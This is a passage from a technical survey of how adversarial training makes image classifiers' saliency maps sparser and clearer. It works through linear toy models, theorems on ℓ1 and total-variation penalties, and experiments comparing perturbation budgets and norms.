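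Both classifiers in the toy problem have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so an ℓ∞ attack of 0.2 lowers both margins by 0.2. The averaging classifier fails because its typical margin before the attack is only 0.1. But its ℓ2 norm is 1/30, compared with 1 for the strong-feature classifier. An ℓ2 attack of length 1.5 therefore lowers the averaging classifier's margin by only 0.05 and leaves it with 93.3% accuracy. The same attack can always reverse the strong feature, which reduces the other classifier's accuracy to 0%. The classifier with the evenly spread gradient is the robust one against this attack, so robustness does not in itself imply sparsity, even in a linear model.

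A smaller example shows the effect of each norm on the choice of weights. Suppose that two features have signals of 1 and 0.8, meaning that a unit of weight on them adds 1 and 0.8 to the margin, and that the classifier needs a margin of 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1, up to rounding:

| Weights | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.61, 0.49) | 1.10 | 0.78 |
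| (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The weights (1, 0) have the smallest ℓ1 norm, because a unit of weight on the second feature adds just as much to the norm but contributes less margin. The weights (0.61, 0.49) have the smallest ℓ2 norm. Because the ℓ2 norm squares each weight, a small weight adds very little to it, so the best ℓ2 solution weights each feature in proportion to its signal, and only features with zero signal get a weight of exactly zero.

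If both signals were 1, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would have the same ℓ1 norm, so the norm would not favour the sparse pair. In real training data, each example also has its own margin requirement, and meeting them all may take many features. The ℓ1 norm therefore favours sparse weights when some features are clearly better than others, but it doesn't guarantee sparsity.

### What adversarial training finds

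Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training finds the sparse classifier in their toy problem. They used a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) and a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the loss becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

A weak feature with weight wᵢ adds −wᵢyxᵢ + ε|wᵢ| to the expression inside the maximum. This addition averages |wᵢ|(ε − η) if the weight has the right sign, and more if the sign is wrong. (The printed proof gives a different mean, but the conclusion holds.) Once ε reaches η, the feature no longer lowers the expression on average, and its randomness raises the expected hinge loss. Setting the weight to zero also lowers the penalty on the weights, so the best classifier gives every weak feature a weight of zero. Tsipras and colleagues state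 the theorem for budgets of at least 2η, though this part of the argument holds for any budget of at least η.

They also proved that standard training does the opposite, giving more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. This result requires η to be at least 4/√d, so with a mean of 0.1 it would take 1,600 weak features instead of 900.

To see whether real data behave similarly, they trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. With a budget of 0.2, test accuracy under attack was 14.95% for the standard classifier and 74.65% for the adversarially trained one. (The table lists a clean test accuracy of 70.05% for the adversarially trained classifier. This must be an error, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy.) Adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute weights from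 41.08 to 13.69.

The lower sum could mean that all the weights shrank together. A plot of each pixel's weight against its correlation with the label is better evidence of sparsity. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a certain level. Some of those weak correlations are probably due to chance. Among 10,000 images, a pixel unrelated to the digit would typically show a correlation of around 0.01, and standard training would tend to give it weight.

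Tsipras and colleagues then reversed the experiment by training standard classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, such a classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This supports their account of the mechanism, since dropping the weak pixels was enough to produce robustness on this task. But a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how a saliency map varies with the object in the photograph.

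### One step of training

Chalasani and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on one artificial distribution. Because the final weights are hard to describe in general, they analysed a single step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each randomly chosen example or small batch. Their model has one layer and a loss of the form g(−y(w·x)), where g is convex and non-decreasing. This setup covers logistic regression and the SVM.

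They first shift each feature so that its means for the two classes are opposite, aᵢ and −aᵢ. The number aᵢ measures the strength of the feature, and its sign shows which class the feature favours. In the toy problem, it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. Differentiating the worst-case loss gives the change in a weight after one example, for a learning rate of 1:

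$$\Delta w_i = g'\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big)\,\big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

The factor g′ is large when the model fits the attacked example badly. Inside the second bracket, yxᵢ moves the weight in the direction that would improve the fit to this example, while the other term moves it towards zero. The pull towards zero depends on the budget but not on the size of the weight, whereas ordinary weight decay weakens as a weight gets smaller.

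The theorem bounds the average of this step. If a feature is independent of the others once the label is known, and its weight isn't zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\Delta w_i\big] \le \bar g'\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where ḡ′ is the average of g′. The left side is the average movement away from zero, so a negative value means that the weight shrinks. The table gives the upper bounds for the toy problem, as multiples of ḡ′.

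| Feature and its current weight | Standard training | ℓ∞ training, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, right sign | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weak, right sign | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weak, wrong sign | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Adversarial training shrinks the weight of a weak feature on average, even when the weight has the right sign, whereas under standard training it can grow. A positive bound doesn't guarantee growth, but the bound becomes exact as the weight approaches zero, so a small weight on the strong feature grows on average.

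The proof uses the convexity of g. Among examples that are otherwise alike, those on which the feature helps most have the largest margins. Convexity makes g′ smallest on these examples, so they influence the step less than examples on which the feature misleads the model. The average of the product is therefore no larger than the product of the averages, which is the right side of the inequality. Conditional independence ensures that the remaining features don't change this ordering.

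When a weight is exactly zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing its feature, so the pull towards zero disappears and the average step becomes ḡ′aᵢ. This gives a weak weight a small push away from zero, and later steps push it back. With finite training steps, such weights should hover near zero rather than settle at exactly zero. The pull also depends on ḡ′, so Chalasani and colleagues expect the shrinkage to be strongest early in training, when the model still makes large errors.

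The theorem fits tabular data better than images, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other even when the label is known. Chalasani and colleagues therefore also prove a version for groups of features, where features may depend on others in their group but not on features outside it. This version bounds a weighted average over the group, with larger weights counting for more. In a photograph, the only group that clearly meets the condition is the whole image, so the theorem shows whether the weights shrink overall but not which pixels keep their weights. Their extension to several classes again assumes that all the features are conditionally independent, and adds another condition on the data.

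### From sparse weights to sparse attributions

In a one-layer model, sparse weights lead directly to a sparse saliency map. If the output is F(x) = A(w·x) for some differentiable function A, the input gradient is A′(w·x) times w. Chalasani and colleagues prove a similar result for integrated gradients with the baseline x′:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x)-F(x')\big]\,\frac{w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)}{w\cdot(x-x')}$$

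Every gradient along the path is a multiple of w, so their average is too, and completeness determines its size. For example, with weights (2, 0, 1), a black baseline and an image with pixel values (0.5, 0.9, 0.3), the pixels contribute 1, 0 and 0.3 to the weighted sum, so they receive 77%, 0% and 23% of the change in output. The brightest pixel receives none of it because its weight is zero. In a deep network, the attributions no longer follow this directly from the weights.

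A second theorem connects adversarial training with stable explanations. Chalasani and colleagues take the integrated gradients of the loss between an image x and a nearby image x′, sum their absolute values, and find the x′ within the perturbation budget that maximizes the sum. They prove that the ordinary loss plus this maximum equals the ℓ∞ adversarial loss. At the worst perturbation, every feature with a non-zero weight raises the loss, so no attribution is negative and, by completeness, the absolute values sum to the total rise in loss.

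This form of stability is weaker than it appears, because the theorem concerns the explanation of the change in loss between the two images. A user would want to know how much the explanation itself changes when the image changes, and Chalasani and colleagues argue only informally that this change is similar to what the theorem covers. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding of Bhusal and colleagues that adversarial training worsened one measure of stability.

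### Adversarial training as a total-variation penalty

A network's gradient differs from image to image, so no single weight vector can represent it. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It first rewrites the adversarial loss to separate the ordinary loss from the increase caused by the attack.

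Suppose that the labels are 0 and 1, the network's output f(x) lies between them, and the loss is |f(x) − y|. For an image with label 0, the loss is f(x), and the attacker tries to raise the output. For an image with label 1, the loss is 1 − f(x), and the attacker tries to lower it. In both cases, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest harmful change in output within the budget. Averaging over the data gives

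$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-y|\Big] = \mathcal R(f)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$$

Here ℛ(f) is the risk, or average ordinary loss. TV_ε(f) is the average harmful change divided by ε. It is called nonlocal total variation because it measures how much the function varies over a small neighbourhood instead of at a single point.

As the budget shrinks, the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, and the largest change per unit of budget becomes the dual norm of the gradient:

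$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)\;\to\;\mathrm{TV}(f)=\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\rho(x)\,dx$$

where ρ(x) is the density of the images. Small-budget ℓ∞ training is therefore close to ordinary training with a penalty on the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, while with an ℓ2 attacker the penalty uses the Euclidean length.

### Selecting one of the best classifiers

The theorem concerns networks that minimise the loss on n training images, plus ε_n times the total variation on those images, plus λ_n times a weight-decay term. The number of hidden neurons is m_n. As n grows, the network becomes wider and both the budget and the weight decay go to zero, at rates that satisfy

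$$\frac{\log^{3/2} n}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to 0, \qquad \frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}\to\alpha \quad\text{with } 0<\alpha<\infty$$

Under these conditions, almost surely, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible risk and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

$$F(f)=\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\rho(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

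The second term, the Barron semi-norm, measures the complexity of f as the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network of this type can compute it. A Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible risk. The theorem thus implies that adversarial training with a vanishing budget uses gradient norm and complexity to choose among the classifiers that fit the data best.

Dividing the training objective by the budget shows where this order of priorities comes from:

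$$\frac{\hat{\mathcal R}_n(f)-\min\mathcal R}{\varepsilon_n}+\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f)+\frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}R_{WD}$$

The hats mark averages over the training images, and R_WD is the weight-decay term. As ε_n goes to zero, the first term grows without limit for any classifier whose risk is above the minimum, so the remaining terms only determine which of the minimum-risk classifiers is selected. But the measured risk has a sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and a network of finite width has an approximation error that shrinks as 1/√m_n. The budget ε_n has to shrink more slowly than these errors, because dividing by it would otherwise magnify them until they outweighed the other terms.

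The rest of the proof uses Gamma-convergence, a technique for showing that the minimisers of a sequence of problems approach the minimisers of a limiting problem. One step shows that when a sequence of networks converges, the networks' values cannot approach anything lower than F's value at the limit. Another step constructs a sequence of networks for every best classifier, with values that approach F's value at that classifier. Weight decay limits the networks' complexity, so a convergent subsequence exists.

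The convergence can be very slow. The paper allows m_n = n and ε_n = λ_n = n^(−1/3), which makes the budget 0.1 for a thousand images and 0.01 for a million. The first term of the scaling condition must go to zero, but with these choices it only falls from about 5.7 for a thousand images to 5.1 for a million. The constants in the proof also matter, so we can't conclude from these values that the theorem fails at such sizes, only that it describes a distant limit.

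### When there is something to select

The selection rule has an effect only if several classifiers share the lowest risk, which depends on the loss. The theorem allows cross-entropy, but each image then has a single best output, the log-odds of the two labels. Because the theorem also assumes that images can occur everywhere in the domain, at most one function can be best, so selecting by gradient norm changes nothing. Any sparsity that adversarial training adds under cross-entropy must come from a budget above zero, where the classifier fits less well in order to have a smaller gradient.

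With the loss |f(x) − y|, the best output is 1 where label 1 is more likely, 0 where label 0 is more likely, and anything in between where the two are equally likely. The theorem assumes that at least one best classifier has a finite Barron semi-norm, which means its output can't jump. Regions that favour different labels must therefore be separated by a band of exact ties, where the output can change gradually. Best classifiers can differ within that band, so the theorem does provide a choice between them there, but such a band is unlikely to exist between photographs of frogs and photographs of ships.

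The step from a small norm to a sparse gradient is also informal. The gradients (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have an ℓ1 norm of 4, but only the first is sparse. Reducing an ℓ1 norm tends to produce zeros when the function also has to preserve some signal, as in the example with signals of 1 and 0.8, but the theorem doesn't prove that this happens here.

Weight decay can work against sparsity. For a linear classifier, F reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 0) minimise this sum only if α is at most 0.25. With a larger α, moving some weight to the second feature lowers the ℓ2 part by more than it raises the ℓ1 part. Setting ε_n = λ_n gives α = 1, and F is then 1.88 for the weights (0.61, 0.49), compared with 2 for (1, 0). The ratio in the paper's experiments with one-hidden-layer networks was 0.01 or less, so the ℓ1 part dominated there.

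One of these experiments used points in a square containing an inner square where the labels were equally likely. The best decision boundary therefore had to run from one corner of the inner square to the opposite one, but could take any route. A standard network with 2,000 neurons drew a jagged boundary around individual training points. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.24 gave a simpler boundary with pieces parallel to the axes. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it has only one large entry along those pieces. In similar experiments with between 100 and 10,000 points, training with the total-variation penalty made the combined gradient and weight-decay term orders of magnitude smaller than standard training did.

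The axis-parallel pieces are weaker evidence than they look. For a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1, the average gradient norm measures the length of the boundary. If the points are evenly spread, an ℓ1 norm measures this length by adding the horizontal and vertical distances along the boundary. The inner square has sides of length 1, so a route along two of its sides and the straight diagonal both have an ℓ1 length of 2, and the ℓ1 term doesn't favour either. Which of these equally good boundaries the network found must have depended on weight decay or chance. An ℓ2 norm gives lengths of 2 and 1.41, so it favours the diagonal, and the networks trained against ℓ2 attacks did learn roughly diagonal boundaries. The data here also change abruptly from region to region, whereas the theorem assumes continuous densities, so the experiment illustrates the exact result but doesn't test it.

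### Deep networks, many classes and the original objective

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because mathematicians have no general counterpart of the Barron space for them. The paper names deep residual networks as a possible exception, since a related theory exists for them. The theorem also covers only two classes. For more classes, the expected penalty is the sum of the average gradient norms of each class's output, taken over the images of that class. On photographs of hummingbirds, such a penalty would constrain the hummingbird output but not directly the goldfish output. Yet on one photograph of a hummingbird, the maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser in the adversarially trained networks. The theory could account for this if the class distributions overlapped enough, but the paper leaves the question open.

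A third gap is that adversarial training is equivalent to the total-variation form for particular losses, such as |f(x) − y| with outputs between 0 and 1, but not for cross-entropy, which most practitioners use. The two objectives gave similar results in the paper's experiments with cross-entropy, which makes the gap less worrying in practice. According to the paper, the original objective should penalize the loss gradient instead of the output gradient. The loss gradient is small for a confidently classified image, whatever its logit gradients, so this penalty would act mostly on images the network is unsure about.

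Even in its own setting, the theorem shows only that the networks' outputs approach those of the limiting classifier on average over the domain. It doesn't guarantee that the gradient at a given image approaches the limiting classifier's gradient there, which someone reading a saliency map would need.

### Why the remaining gradient follows contours

None of these results explains why the remaining large entries fall on the outline of the object. The ℓ1 norm depends on the sizes of the entries, not their positions. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would remove any recognisable contours, but each theorem would still hold. Alignment theory and boundary tilting address the direction of the gradient, but neither singles out contours.

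The toy problem with strong and weak features suggests a partial answer. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on either side of an outline have values 0.2 and 0.8. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.03 can reduce the difference from 0.6 to 0.54 but can't remove it. If two neighbouring pixels in a faint texture have values 0.48 and 0.52, the same attacker can reverse their order. High-contrast outlines would then behave like the strong feature and faint textures like the weak ones. This fits Zhang and Zhu's finding that robust networks depend less on texture. But it's only an analogy, because the theorems about strong and weak features concern linear models.

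The analogy also doesn't explain why the inside of an object stays dark in the map. If a pale dog stands against a dark background, the pixels in the middle of its body differ from the background as much as those at its edge do, so they are just as hard for an attacker to disguise. The ℓ1 norm would be the same whether a classifier put its weight on the edge, on the middle or evenly over the whole body. The emphasis on the edge must have another cause, perhaps the way convolutional filters respond to changes in brightness, or the fact that the outline carries more information about the class than the fur does. The theorems about sparsity don't establish which explanation is correct.

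## How the perturbation budget and the norm change the maps

In the linear theory, a larger budget removes more of the weak features, and only an ℓ∞ adversary favours a sparse gradient. Researchers have trained deep networks with different budgets and norms, so these predictions can be compared with real saliency maps. The budgets first need a common scale, because a budget of 4 in one paper can be a weaker attack than a budget of 0.02 in another.

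### Converting between norms

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 4/255 changes every value by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

The length depends on the number of values, so the same budget gives only 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

An ℓ2 budget of 6.1 is still not equivalent to an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ℓ2 adversary can make every change that the ℓ∞ adversary can, but it can also spend its whole budget on 37 values and switch each of them from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 budget that does equal damage is therefore smaller than 6.1, and its size depends on the gradient. Under the linear approximation, the rise in loss is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient g, so the two attacks are equally strong when

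$$\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_\infty} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

If the gradient looks like Gaussian noise, the ratio of its ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm is about 310 for a 224×224-pixel image, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 4.9. If the gradient is sparser, with a Hoyer measure of 0.5, the corresponding ℓ2 budget is about 3. The Hoyer measure uses the same ratio, so training that makes the gradient sparser also changes the ℓ2 budget that corresponds to a given ℓ∞ budget.

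Clean accuracy gives a rough way to compare budgets across norms. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists it for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with many budgets in both norms. The table pairs each ℓ∞ budget with the ℓ2 budget that gave the closest clean accuracy. The standard network scored 75.80%.

| ℓ∞ budget | Longest possible change (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy (%) | Closest ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy (%) |
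|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.8 | 73.73 | 0.25 | 74.14 |
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 72.05 | 0.5 | 73.16 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 69.10 | 1 | 70.43 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 63.86 | 3 | 62.83 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 54.53 | 5 | 56.13 |

An ℓ∞ budget reduced accuracy about as much as an ℓ2 budget set to between a third and a half of the largest ℓ2 change the ℓ∞ budget allows. Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal robustness, but setting the ℓ2 budget equal to that largest change would compare a mild ℓ∞ adversary with a severe ℓ2 one.

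### How small a budget is enough

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) looked for clear gradients in networks with little robustness. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

| Training budget | Clean images | PGD attack, 4/255 | PGD attack, 8/255 |
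|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

Judging by eye, they found that the gradients of all the adversarially trained networks aligned well with the image, even at 1/255, where training did not reduce clean accuracy. They also used PGD to change the images by up to 32/255. Attacks on the standard network added only noise, but attacks on the others often made a cat look something like a dog, or a frog like a deer.

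Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that networks without high robustness can have these properties. That is true of strong attacks, but the network trained at 1/255 kept 34% accuracy under an attack four times its training budget, while the standard network kept almost none. The experiment therefore doesn't separate clear gradients from robustness. It suggests that most of the visible change comes with the first small gain in robustness, although a viewer comparing a few pictures could easily miss later improvements.

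Adversarial training may lower accuracy in other settings, even though it did not in this one. Their standard network scored 90.9%, well below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their own, so a comparison with a better-trained baseline might have shown a drop. On ImageNet, training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by almost four points. Accuracy there stayed nearly unchanged only with much weaker training, such as an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, which gave 75.59%.

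Aggarwal and colleagues also found small budgets more useful than larger ones for locating objects. They trained ResNet-50 networks to identify bird species, drew a box around the bird from each network's heatmap, and counted the box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The standard network located 60.4% of the birds. The smallest budget raised this to 77.9%, but a budget four times as large gave only 69.9%.

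### When larger budgets bring the noise back

Skin lesions are a harder test than birds, because a diagnosis may depend on small changes of texture and colour rather than on a familiar outline. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to tell melanomas from moles and benign keratoses, using 2,400 training images of 224 × 224 pixels and ℓ2 adversaries of different strengths.

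The standard network's gradient was noisy and mostly unrelated to the lesion. The maps became more coherent at budgets of 0.5, 2 and 4. Noise began to return at 9, although the lesion was still visible. In a second set of images, the maps were clearest at budgets between about 3 and 5 and very noisy from 8 upwards. Budgets of 8 and 9 are severe by ImageNet standards, since an ℓ2 budget of 5 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by almost 20 points.

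Margeloiu and colleagues suggest a budget of 4 for an image of 50,000 pixels, scaled in proportion to the input size. This works if "size" means the image's width. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many pixels, but changing each pixel by the same amount as before only doubles the L2 norm of the perturbation. Scaling the budget by the number of pixels would therefore make the adversary too strong on large images.

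They also noticed that the best budget seemed to differ from image to image. A budget of 4 gave fairly clear maps for three lesions and a noisy one for a fourth. They propose treating the budget as a setting of the explanation, with a best value for each image. But when they retrained the same network with a different random seed, which changed only the order of the training images, the maps also changed noticeably. If each budget has only one training run, the apparent best value for an image may only reflect which run happened to give a clean map. Results from other attribution methods also suggest chance variation between training runs. When they covered patches of the image and recorded the drop in probability, the maps were good at a budget of 4.5 but incoherent at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. With Grad-CAM, which locates evidence in the last convolutional layer, the best map came from a budget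 of 1.5.

A more basic problem with choosing a budget for each image is that the training budget changes the network itself, whereas SmoothGrad's noise level changes only the map. A map from a network trained at a budget of 4 can't explain a diagnosis by a network trained at 1. In one image, the map at a budget of 1 mostly highlighted hairs lying across the skin, while the maps at larger budgets highlighted the lesion. If the first network did respond to the hairs, its map was correct, and choosing a better-looking map would have hidden a fault in the network.

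Measurements also support the return of noise seen in these pictures. Srinivas and colleagues, who found the clearest gradients at intermediate robustness, compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, which can estimate the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the training data. They measured similarity with LPIPS, a metric that compares the activations two images produce in another network and matches human judgments well. On CIFAR-10, averaged over ten random seeds, the similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked and then fell. This held for ℓ2 adversarial training and two other robust training methods. On full-size ImageNet, where they used existing networks, they saw only the rise. On a 64-pixel version of ImageNet, they trained networks with still larger budgets, and both similarity and accuracy declined.

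A small extension of the linear theory produces a similar collapse. Suppose that four independent features have strengths of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9, and that a feature loses its weight once the ℓ∞ budget reaches its strength. A budget of 0.03 removes one feature, 0.07 removes two, and 0.2 leaves only the strongest. A budget of 1 removes all four, so the classifier gives the same answer for every image and its gradient is zero. A deep network near this point would have a very small gradient, and rescaling that gradient for display would magnify any remaining noise.

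### Sparsity rises with the ℓ∞ budget

The same example predicts that maps become sparser as the budget grows, until the classifier fails. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* tested how sparsity depends on the budget by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets, using five random seeds for each and the same weight decay throughout. It also measured sparsity in the ℓ∞-trained ImageNet ResNet-50 networks whose accuracies appear in the table above.

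On both datasets, a larger budget gave lower clean accuracy, higher accuracy under a PGD attack of 8/255, and a smaller average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Thresholded sparsity and the Hoyer measure, which does not depend on the gradient's size, both rose. The results hardly varied between seeds. Even small budgets, at which accuracy stayed close to the standard network's, gave clearly sparser gradients with a much lower ℓ1 norm. These measurements agree with what Aggarwal and colleagues saw by eye.

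The measurements show sparsity increasing with ε, but one caption in the paper appears to say the opposite. It describes a row of ResNet-50 maps for a hummingbird photograph as converging to a sparse map with *decreasing* ε. The wording fits the paper's theorem, in which the budget shrinks while the numbers of training images and neurons grow without limit. But the ResNet-50 networks all have the same size and the same training images. With data and architecture fixed, adversarial training with a tiny budget is almost the same as standard training, so its maps should approach the standard network's noisy map.

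The Hoyer measure is better evidence of sparsity than the pictures, which are a poor guide because the paper rescaled them without capping extreme entries.

This series is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it. For a fixed dataset, the total-variation form of adversarial training multiplies the gradient penalty by ε, so a larger budget penalizes the gradient's ℓ1 norm more heavily. Rising sparsity is therefore unsurprising. The sparsest map isn't necessarily the best one, because a large enough penalty removes features that the network needs.

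### Clear maps that are not sparse

The paper repeated the CIFAR-10 series with an ℓ2 adversary. Training again changed clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the gradient's ℓ1 norm, but the Hoyer measure stayed roughly level and fell somewhat at larger budgets. In a separate series without an adversary, stronger weight decay also had very little effect on the measure. These results support the claim that the extra sparsity comes from the ℓ∞ norm rather than from robustness in general.

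Yet networks trained against ℓ2 adversaries have gradients that look clear to people. Tsipras and colleagues found recognisable objects in the gradients of both their ℓ∞ and their ℓ2 networks, and Margeloiu and colleagues used only ℓ2 adversaries. The closest comparison is with Srinivas and colleagues, who also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ2 adversary and whose gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's pictures over a range of budgets. It seems that a gradient can become much clearer without becoming sparser, although nobody measured both properties on the same networks and the two papers' training recipes may differ.

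The definition of the Hoyer measure makes this possible. Suppose a map has the value 1 everywhere inside an animal that fills half the picture, and 0.3 everywhere outside it. The silhouette would be easy to recognise. For a map the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the Hoyer measure would be 0.12, whereas Gaussian noise scores about 0.21. The map is less sparse than the noise because it has many fairly large entries. The silhouette is clear because of where those entries are, but their positions don't affect the measure.

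Sparsity and visual clarity are therefore different properties and need different explanations. The ℓ1 penalty can account for sparsity, but it can't be the general reason for clarity, since ℓ2 training produces clear maps without it. Srinivas and colleagues' explanation, that robust training suppresses sensitivity to changes off the image manifold, applies to both norms. Because sparsity and clarity are different, a higher Gini index or Hoyer measure is not evidence that a map has become easier to read.

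### Choosing the penalty to shape the map

If the adversary's norm determines the penalty on the gradient, one can start from the kind of map one wants and work backwards to the adversary. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, do this by replacing the fixed budget with a cost h(δ), which the adversary pays for its perturbation. With the loss treated as linear around the image, the worst case becomes

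$$\max_\delta\,\big[L(x)+\delta\cdot g-h(\delta)\big] = L(x)+h^\star(g), \qquad h^\star(g)=\max_\delta\,\big[\delta\cdot g-h(\delta)\big]$$

Here g is the loss gradient, and h* is the *Fenchel conjugate* of h. For a convex penalty h*, taking the conjugate again gives back h, so one can choose the penalty and then compute the adversary that enforces it. A hard budget is the special case where h is zero within the budget and infinite outside it.

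The table shows three such penalties for the four-pixel loss gradient (4, −2, 2, −1). The first two pixels form one patch and the last two form the other. The budget is 0.03 in the first two rows, and the last row uses ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.005.

| Wanted structure | Penalty on the gradient | Constraint on the adversary | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | ε times the ℓ1 norm | No value may change by more than ε | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) |
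| Few patches | ε times the sum of the patches' ℓ2 norms | No patch's change may be longer than ε | (0.027, −0.013, 0.027, −0.013) |
| Few pixels, chosen more stably | ε₁ times the ℓ1 norm plus ε₂ times the squared ℓ2 norm | Changes up to ε₁ are free, and the cost then rises quadratically | (0.05, −0.03, 0.03, −0.02) |

Statisticians call the second penalty a *group norm* and the third an *elastic net*. The group norm treats each patch as a unit, so it should set whole patches to zero and leave connected regions. The squared term in the elastic net makes the best solution less sensitive to small changes in the data.

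Gong and colleagues tested the penalties on ImageNette with EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The main results used the one-step perturbations from the table. For the ℓ1 penalty, this perturbation is FGSM.

| Training | Gini index | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 89.0 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 0.57 | 90.5 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.1 | 0.66 | 78.9 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.1 | 0.50 | 86.8 |
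| Group norm, ε = 1 | 0.53 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01 | 0.57 | 87.7 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.62 | 84.7 |

The network with the sparsest maps lost ten points of accuracy, although Gong and colleagues describe the losses as zero or minor. It also scored lower than the network with the smallest ℓ1 budget in a test that removes pixels. The gain in sparsity at that smallest budget is surprising, because Bhusal and colleagues found almost no change in the Gini index on the same dataset with their own adversarially trained network. The budget alone evidently doesn't determine how sparse the map is.

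The group norm hardly raised the Gini index, but this isn't a failure, because the norm penalises the number of active patches, whereas the index treats every pixel separately. A fairer test would compute the index over patches or count the connected regions in each map. Gong and colleagues show pictures but report neither measure, so whether the group norm produces the intended structure remains unproven.

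The evidence for the elastic net is better. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different random seeds and partly different training images, and compared the two maps for each test image. All three adversarial methods made the maps more alike than standard training did, and the elastic net had the largest effect. This is relevant to the skin-lesion maps, which changed visibly when the network was retrained with a new seed.

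Gong and colleagues also added the penalties directly to the training objective, without an adversary, and the maps stayed unstructured. They take this as a sign that direct penalties are hard to optimise. The difficulty can't be universal, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a direct gradient penalty produced the same correlation with image edges as adversarial training.

They also applied Adebayo and colleagues' label test to adversarial training. The network trained on shuffled labels gave the same prediction for every image, so its gradient was zero everywhere. They read this as a sign that the maps reflect the relation between images and labels. But the test requires a network that has memorised the shuffled labels, and this one had not, so the result does not show whether the outlines come from resistance to perturbations alone.

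### Training the map to match human attention

The most direct way to shape a map is to specify where it should be bright. Gong and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species, together with maps A of where experts looked when identifying them. Instead of giving every pixel the same weight, they trained on the perturbation

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\big(\max A-2A\big)\odot\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

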